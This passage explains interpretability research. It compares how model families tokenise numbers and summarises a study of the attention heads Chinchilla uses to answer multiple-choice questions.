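The differences between families are hard to attribute to family alone, because the Llama and Gemma models are also larger and tuned to follow instructions. Judging by where the second number starts, Llama also seems to split a four-digit number into two tokens, while Qwen and Gemma use four. Llama's first token would then cover several digits, which could let the comparison begin earlier.

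### Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a large model, shows to what extent a label based on attention can be correct. It examines how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. One prompt contains a question about when Marx said religion would disappear, followed by four answers labelled A to D and the text "Answer: (". The model has to identify the right answer and then give its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version could identify some of the right answers but couldn't give the matching letters.

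They began with effects. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. They then sorted the heads into four types by attention, weighted by the length of the value vectors:

- "correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer;
- "uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels;
- "single letter" heads attend mostly to one particular label;
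- "amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens.

These heads attend to the labels and not to the answer texts. Their attention patterns therefore rule out the explanation that the model copies each label into the text of its answer, finds the right text and reads the label from there, much as an induction head would.

The patterns were less useful for establishing what the heads do. The name "amplification" is a guess based on where these heads attend and how late in the model they are. Most single-letter heads can't choose an answer by themselves, because they attend to the same label whichever answer is right. Patching also showed a large effect for L24H18, though its direct contribution is much smaller. It attends to the text of the right answer and supplies information to the queries of the correct-letter heads.

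Lieberum and colleagues then tested how the correct-letter heads identify the correct letter. They could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that those dimensions encode an item's place in a list. If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads' values at the numbers looked intact, but the heads attended very little to those positions.
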